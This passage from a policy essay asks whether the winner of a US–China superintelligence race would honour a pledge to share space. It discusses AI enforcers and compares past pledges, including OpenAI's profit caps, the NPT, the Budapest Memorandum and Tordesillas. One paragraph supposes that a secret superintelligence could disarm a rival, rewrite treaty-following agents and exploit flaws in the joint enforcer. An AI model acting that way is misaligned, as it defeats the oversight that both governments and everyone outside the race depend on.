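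Each side would need great confidence in those checks. A country with better researchers might hide a flaw that its rival's experts could not find. The enforcer would also have to match the most capable AI either side might secretly own, so building it would amount to building a superintelligence, which both sides were already racing to do. Until it was ready, the deal would depend on some other protection.

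According to Forethought's essay on nightwatchmen, deals between distant parties need a local enforcer. In its example, Earl on Earth agrees to run computers that generate bliss, and in return Andy in the Andromeda galaxy agrees to run simulated copies of Earl. From a distance, the two kinds of computer look much alike. If Andy cheats, Earl may not find out for two million years, and he will have kept his side of the bargain the whole time. The losing side of an AI race would be in Earl's position while it waited for its share of another galaxy, so Forethought would send a guard with every probe.

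Using several designs for the guards would prevent one bug from affecting them all, but it would make it more likely that at least one design is faulty. If each design independently had a 1% chance of a serious flaw, using one design everywhere would leave a 1% chance that every guard failed. With 100 designs, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one was flawed, though each would guard only a hundredth of the colonies. Variety is better if a faulty guard endangers only its own colony's neighbours, but a single design is better if one rogue colony could destroy everybody, for instance through some undiscovered physical process that spreads at the speed of light.

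Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of one another's reach. The loser's share would then need no enforcer, because no one else could reach it.

### Joint projects and shared ownership

If the two sides merged their AI programmes, as Goldstein and Salib propose, neither would have to trust a winner's promise to share. But each partner would still have to stop the other from copying the joint project's work and continuing alone. Whichever country housed the computers could also expel the foreign staff once the work succeeded.

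Forethought compares merging to European integration, which aimed to make member states depend on one another so heavily that war would become unthinkable. Those countries depended on one another's workers, customers and factories. A country with superintelligence might soon replace all of these with its own machines, so the dependence could disappear just when the partners most needed it.

Agreeing on the terms of a merger would be hard too. Friedman notes that *AI 2040* gives Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which makes the deal attractive to Beijing and probably unacceptable to Washington. China's leaders might understand the danger of superintelligence and still prefer a weaker AI industry under their own control to an international project that exposed their research. In the United States, private companies own the laboratories, Congress controls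 the money, and the Senate has to approve formal treaties.

The foreign shareholders in Bostrom's plan for open global investment would be in a weaker position than a partner government. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* doubted that any American government would leave superintelligence in private hands if it took the technology seriously, and cited the Defense Production Act and earlier nationalisations. If Washington took over the companies, it could pay foreign shareholders whatever it chose.

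Outsiders would have the least protection under any of these arrangements. A commenter on the critique of the AI Futures Project's plan argued that for every plan that spreads power widely, there is a nearly identical one that keeps power with those carrying it out, who would always do better to choose it. The United States and China may be able to hold each other to their promises to one another, but neither has much reason to hold the other to a promise made to a country outside the race, such as Bolivia.

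Forethought suggests combining these methods because they fail in different ways. If four safeguards each had a 50% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. But the failures would not be independent, because one successful deception could defeat all four safeguards at once. A secret superintelligence could outgrow its rival, disarm it, rewrite its own side's treaty-following agents and look for flaws in the joint enforcer.

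### Until the loser can reach its share

Even an honest winner would have to protect the loser for a long time. The loser's galaxies would be millions of light years away, while its people would be on or near Earth, within reach of the winner's weapons. A government in that position could not safely dispute its share, because it would depend on the winner for everything else.

Launching the loser's probes first would shorten the wait. The lightest probes would need only a few hours of the Sun's output, so the winner could deliver most of what it had pledged almost at once. Once the probes had left, no later government could call them back.

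A faster probe could still overtake the loser's probes. At 99% of the speed of light, a journey of a million light years takes about 1,010,000 years, and at 99.9% it takes about 1,001,000. The winner could wait nine thousand years, launch slightly faster probes, and reach the loser's galaxies first. Whether it could also take a galaxy that was already settled depends on whether defence is easier than attack in space. If it is, the loser needs protection only until its probes have arrived and built defences. Otherwise it needs protection for as long as anyone can reach it.

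The people who signed the pledge will not be in charge for most of that time. Each new government can decide again whether to honour it, and some will have come to power by opposing it. If each had a 95% chance of keeping the promise, the chance that twenty in a row would keep it is only about 36%. A longer-lived ruler would mean fewer successors, but the treaty would then depend on a dictator staying in power indefinitely. Handing over the probes early, or giving enforcement to an AI that no successor can change, avoids the problem but makes any mistake in the terms permanent.

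### How long such an agreement might last

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* cites a supplement in which another member of the team that designed Plan A estimates that an international slowdown has about a 50% chance of breaking down or degrading significantly in its first ten years. Friedman quotes the figure as roughly 48%. The estimate includes agreements that decay without collapsing. The same team member puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the agreement, or forces the others to abandon it, at about 20%, and considers a breakdown the bigger danger.

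These numbers are for verified limits on AI, which governments would have to enforce every day, not for a promise to divide space. But Plan A delays negotiations over dividing space until about eleven years after the signing. If the agreement had a 48% chance of breaking down over ten years, at a steady rate, it would have slightly less than an even chance of lasting until then. At the same rate, only about one agreement in seven would last thirty years.

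If a pledge to share 10% had a 52% chance of surviving, it would cut the gap between winning and losing by about 40% for governments with logarithmic values. The race would be noticeably safer but still dangerous. The 52% figure is generous because it is a ten-year estimate that doesn't cover the period after the race, when the temptation to break the pledge would be greatest.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan doesn't try to stop AI development for good because treaties don't last forever, and it would be better for the race to resume under good conditions than in the chaos after a treaty suddenly collapses. A pledge to share space can't be designed to end this way, because it is worthless unless it outlasts the race.

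Friedman's main criticism is that inspectors can detect a breach but cannot give either government a reason to keep accepting the agreement as technology, leaders and the balance of power change. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse, along with outside arbitration and domestic laws that could survive a change of leader. Each government could then watch the other keep small promises before relying on a large one. But a government that keeps small promises to an equal may not keep a large one when nobody can punish it, so its record would be weak evidence, and a pledge to share would not really be tested until one side had won.

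## How earlier promises to share gains have held

Nobody has won a race to superintelligence, so the best evidence on whether a winner would share comes from earlier promises by leading parties to weaker ones. A company, several rich individuals and a number of governments have made such promises, but none became as dominant as the owner of a superintelligence might.

### OpenAI's cap on profits

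In March 2019 OpenAI, until then a nonprofit laboratory, created a company that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cap returns for investors and employees, with first-round investors limited to 100 times what they put in. The nonprofit would own everything beyond the caps, which OpenAI expected to be most of the money if it succeeded.

OpenAI's profit cap was more generous than the windfall clause, which takes at most half of each extra dollar. But the announcement allowed OpenAI to update the arrangement as the world changed. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites press reports from 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap of 100 times the investment would reach about 620 times after ten years.

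In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would drop its profit caps. In a letter to employees published by OpenAI (2025), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many strong companies. This is an odd reason to remove them, because if no company dominates, profits are less likely to reach the caps, and keeping them costs investors little. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted to secure funding. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*, the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured.

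The restructuring took effect in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the company, Microsoft holds roughly 27%, and employees and other investors hold the rest. All own ordinary shares with no cap on returns. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

A hostile essay, *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, estimates the nonprofit's loss at more than $250 billion, and perhaps more than $500 billion. It also cites the columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps would have limited investors to about $272 billion in total. The table uses Levine's figure to compare what the nonprofit would own under each arrangement.

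| Value of the whole company | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $300 billion | $28 billion | $78 billion |
| $500 billion | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9.7 trillion | $2.6 trillion, plus the additional shares |

On these figures, the caps were worth more to the nonprofit than its new stake once the company's value passed about $370 billion. OpenAI removed the caps when the company was worth about $500 billion. The actual threshold is probably higher, because Levine's estimate is too low according to the essay, and OpenAI has raised more money since. Still, the nonprofit gave up the most in the event of extreme success, which is what sharing pledges are meant for.

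The caps were part of OpenAI's agreements with its investors, so they had legal force. But the parties could change those agreements, and the nonprofit's board approved the new terms unanimously. Humanity, the intended beneficiary, had no vote and was legally represented by the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity".

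OpenAI first planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California won concessions. The Foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. OpenAI's agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) requires 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change in the company's control or mission, and it sends disputes to a San Francisco court. Neither state's published conditions restore a profit cap. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* points out that without one, OpenAI has no legal duty to share AGI profits with the world beyond its taxes and the nonprofit's stake.

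Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company in 2024 and asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust. In May 2026 the jury found that he had missed a three-year deadline for suing, and the judge dismissed his claims (Goldman 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had broken a promise.

The public may still gain a great deal. The OpenAI Foundation's tax filing valued its holdings at $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation gave away about $41 million that year, but it had received its shares only in late October. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced a $25 billion commitment, with no deadline, to curing diseases and making society more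 resilient to AI.

In 2019 OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise. A version of this commitment survived the restructuring. It covers safety-conscious rivals with a good chance of building AGI within two years, but OpenAI decides whether a rival qualifies.

### What the founders have promised

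Several leaders of AI companies have also promised to give away their own wealth. Musk in 2012 and Altman in 2024 signed the Giving Pledge, which commits them to giving away more than half of their fortunes during their lifetimes or in their wills. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that all of the company's co-founders had pledged 80% of their wealth. He has also taken the Giving What We Can pledge to donate 10%.

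None of these pledges is legally binding. The Giving Pledge's organisers call it a moral commitment, and no particular charity can sue for the money. The Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington think tank that campaigns against inequality, reported in 2025 that only eight of the 22 American signers who had died had given away at least half of their wealth.

Scott Alexander nevertheless finds such promises reassuring. His Astral Codex Ten post *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* addresses well-off people in Silicon Valley who fear that anyone who isn't rich before superintelligence arrives will be stuck in a permanent underclass. He thinks the future will most likely bring either annihilation or plenty for all, with a small chance of something in between, where a few oligarchs own everything. Even then, he argues half-jokingly, Amodei's 10% pledge would leave his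 readers with a terraformed moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

If anything, a moon each is too modest. If Amodei ended up with only one galaxy of 100 billion stars, a tenth of it would provide more than one star for each of the eight billion people alive. But someone who had made such a pledge would have to be among the oligarchs, keep the promise when nobody could enforce it, and spend the wealth on people alive today, even though the pledge leaves the choice of cause to the giver.

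Alexander's argument has some force as a point about personal comfort, but it would do little to reassure a rival government, because the owner of a moon would live under the power of whoever owned the galaxy. Chinese leaders deciding whether to race have even less reason to rely on an American executive's conscience, since Washington could take over the company.

### Minerals on the deep seabed

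In the 1970s many governments expected companies from rich countries to begin mining metal-rich nodules on the deep ocean floor, which belongs to no country. The 1982 Law of the Sea Convention declared these minerals the common heritage of mankind and created the International Seabed Authority, which must share the proceeds of mining equitably.

The terms favoured poorer countries. A company that wanted a mining site had to identify two and leave one for the Authority, which would either mine it through its own business or reserve it for developing countries. Companies also had to make their technology available to the Authority's business. They could pay the Authority either a royalty of 5% of the metals' value, rising to 12% after ten years, or a lower royalty plus a share of profits that reached 70% in the highest bracket.

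The countries whose companies could mine the deep seabed had little reason to accept the sharing terms of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign, and most other industrial countries put off ratifying. By late 1993 the Convention had enough ratifications to come into force a year later, but almost all of them came from developing countries.

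Governments rewrote the mining rules in July 1994, four months before the Convention took effect. They dropped the production limits and member states' duty to pay for the Authority's first mine. They also ended compulsory technology transfer, as UNCLOS Debate's *Technology Transfer* explains. They replaced the fixed royalties with an agreement that payments should be similar to those for mining on land. They reserved a seat on the Authority's council for the United States, which still hasn't joined.

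The rule for sharing proceeds from seabed mining binds the roughly 170 members of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it has not yet been applied to any revenue. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for companies to mine the international seabed under a 1980 American law. At that point nobody had mined it commercially, so the International Seabed Authority had no proceeds to share.

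Governments have had the same argument about space. *The impact of US-China strategic competition on the idea of space* (Freeman, 2025) describes how the 1979 Moon Agreement extended the idea of common heritage to the Moon and other celestial bodies. The United States never endorsed the agreement. A 2015 American law gives US citizens ownership of any resources they recover in space, and a 2020 executive order rejected the view of space as a global commons. China once objected to the term "global commons", but its ambassador to the United Nations applied it to space in 2024. Freeman suggests that this lets China present itself as the champion of universal access. The United States is the country most likely to be asked to pledge to share the cosmic endowment, and such a pledge would go against its current policy.

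### Nuclear technology for countries without the bomb

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and recognises five nuclear-armed states. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members in a position to help agreed to share equipment, materials and knowledge. The five also agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

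Suppliers have largely kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology. South Korea bought its first power reactor from an American company and now builds reactors abroad. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps about 150 countries use nuclear techniques in medicine, farming and other fields, although this work relies mainly on voluntary contributions of around €100 million a year.

Countries that export nuclear technology have been much less willing to share the parts that can also be used to make bombs. In 1974 India, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agreed to be cautious about selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Many developing countries see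 this as a retreat from the treaty's original bargain.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its main restriction on reactor and fuel sales. India thus obtained much of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty offers countries for giving up the bomb, while keeping its own weapons. It got the exemption partly because the United States wanted it as a partner, since Pakistan also had nuclear weapons and got no such deal.

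The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is legally binding, but its vague wording makes a breach hard to prove. It doesn't specify how much technology suppliers must share or when disarmament must happen. The Marshall Islands sued Britain over disarmament in 2014. Two years later the International Court of Justice dismissed the case on its president's casting vote, finding that the two countries had no legal dispute when the case began.

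A dissatisfied member can also leave on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, so the countries without nuclear weapons can no longer use renewals to demand better terms.

### Ukraine's fuel and Ukraine's borders

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads were in Ukraine, although Moscow kept control of the launch codes. Ukraine gave up the warheads in return for nuclear fuel and promises about its security.

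Russia delivered the nuclear fuel it had promised Ukraine in exchange for warheads. The deal, signed in January 1994, gave Russia ten months to send fuel containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for Ukraine's power stations, while Ukraine sent at least 200 warheads to Russia. Either side could have stopped if the other did. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996.

In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders, not to use force against it and not to coerce it economically. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the UN Security Council if anyone attacked it with nuclear weapons. The English text uses the word "assurances", which American negotiators had chosen over "guarantees" to avoid a duty to defend Ukraine.

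Whether the memorandum is legally binding is disputed. The US government has treated it as a political commitment and never asked the Senate to approve it, while Ukraine registered it with the United Nations as a treaty.

Russia kept its promises to Ukraine under the 1994 Budapest Memorandum for a little over 19 years, then seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. In 2014 President Putin argued that the revolution in Kyiv had created a new state, with which Russia had signed nothing. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against the 2022 invasion and ignored an order from the International Court of Justice to suspend its military operations. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons and money, though the memorandum did not require them to.

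It is unclear whether keeping the warheads would have protected Ukraine. Ukraine would first have needed to gain control of them, which might have taken a year or more, while Russia and the United States both pressed it to stop.

### A line through unmapped lands

Spain was ahead of its rivals when Columbus returned from the Caribbean in March 1493. Pope Alexander VI soon awarded it the lands beyond a line 100 leagues west of the Azores and Cape Verde islands. King João II of Portugal prepared a fleet and demanded better terms. In the Treaty of Tordesillas of June 1494, Spain agreed to move the line to 370 leagues west of Cape Verde and leave everything east of it to Portugal. This gave Portugal eastern Brazil, which, as far as historians know, no European had yet seen.

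The Treaty of Tordesillas provided for a joint expedition to mark the line between Spanish and Portuguese claims within ten months, but the two crowns never sent it. Nobody could measure longitude accurately at sea, and the treaty didn't settle where the boundary ran on the far side of the world. Both powers therefore claimed the Moluccas, the islands that grew Europe's cloves, until Spain gave up its claim in 1529 for 350,000 ducats. Spain later colonised the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side, while Portuguese settlers moved far west of the line in Brazil. In 1750 the two countries abandoned the line and broadly let each other keep what they occupied.

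The treaty bound Spain and Portugal and, despite these encroachments, shaped their empires for 250 years. Other powers ignored it. England sent John Cabot across the Atlantic in 1497, and France sent Jacques Cartier in 1534. King Francis I reportedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that excluded him. In the seventeenth century the Dutch took over much of Portugal's spice trade and occupied part of Brazil for 24 years.

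### Cost, retaliation and enforcement

| Promise | Did it hold? | Cost of keeping it | Promisee's power to retaliate | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit caps | No, a 26% stake replaced them | Potentially trillions of dollars for investors | None | Two attorneys general, who protected control but not the caps |
| Founders' pledges | Too early to tell | Between 10% and 80% of a fortune | None | None |
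| Seabed revenue | Weakened before mining began | High under the 1982 terms | Little | A tribunal, for members only |
| Peaceful nuclear technology | Mostly | Low, and often profitable | Could leave and build a bomb | Inspectors check the recipients, not the suppliers |
| Ukraine's borders | For 19 years | Forgoing territory Russia wanted | Weak after disarming | A Security Council where Russia has a veto |
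| Tordesillas line | Broadly, between the two signatories | Moderate | Strong on both sides | The pope |

Promises were easier to keep when they required giving up little, as the supply of reactors shows, but how much a promisor feels it is giving up depends on what it wants. Russia invaded Ukraine even though leaving it alone would have taken nothing Russia already owned. OpenAI's caps on investor returns became more burdensome as the company grew, because they would eventually have taken every extra dollar from investors who value the next billion about as much as the last. A government with linear values would care about each additional galaxy about as much as the last, though a 10% pledge would let it keep most of each one.

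OpenAI resembles the winner of an AI race in that it made its promise while small and dropped it when it was far more valuable. But it still needed SoftBank's money and the approval of two states. A government with a decisive strategic advantage would need neither, so it would face less pressure either to break its promise or to keep it.

The threat of retaliation explains more of the record. The leading powers mostly kept their promises to Portugal, which could attack Spanish ships, and to countries without nuclear weapons, which could build them. Ukraine received its fuel while it still had warheads to withhold, but its borders were secure only as long as Russia chose to respect them. If both sides in an AI race agreed to grow in step, each could retaliate against the other, as Spain and Portugal could, but a loser waiting for its galaxies would depend on the winner choosing to keep its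 promise, as Ukraine depended on Russia.

The loser of a race to superintelligence could in some ways expect better treatment than Ukraine received. Russia wanted Ukraine itself, while a winner with diminishing returns to resources might have little use for a tenth of the distant galaxies. But Ukraine could still fight, and Russia has lost many soldiers and a lot of money by breaking its word. The loser of the race might be unable to impose any losses on the winner.

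Outside enforcement worked best when the enforcer had legal power over the party that made the promise, as the attorneys general had over OpenAI. No authority had such power over Russia, and the pope's approval did not stop Catholic France from exploring lands he had awarded to others. Two powers with superintelligence would be better able than Spain and Portugal to keep outsiders away, so a division between them could last longer and leave everyone else with less.

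For countries outside the AI race, the seabed negotiations are the closest parallel. Everyone knew which countries had the technology to mine, so those countries had no risk of losing to insure against. They rejected the generous terms for sharing the gains and returned only after the countries without the technology had given up most of those terms. In negotiations over the galaxies, Bolivia would be in a similar position to the countries without mining technology, but would have even less that the leading countries need.
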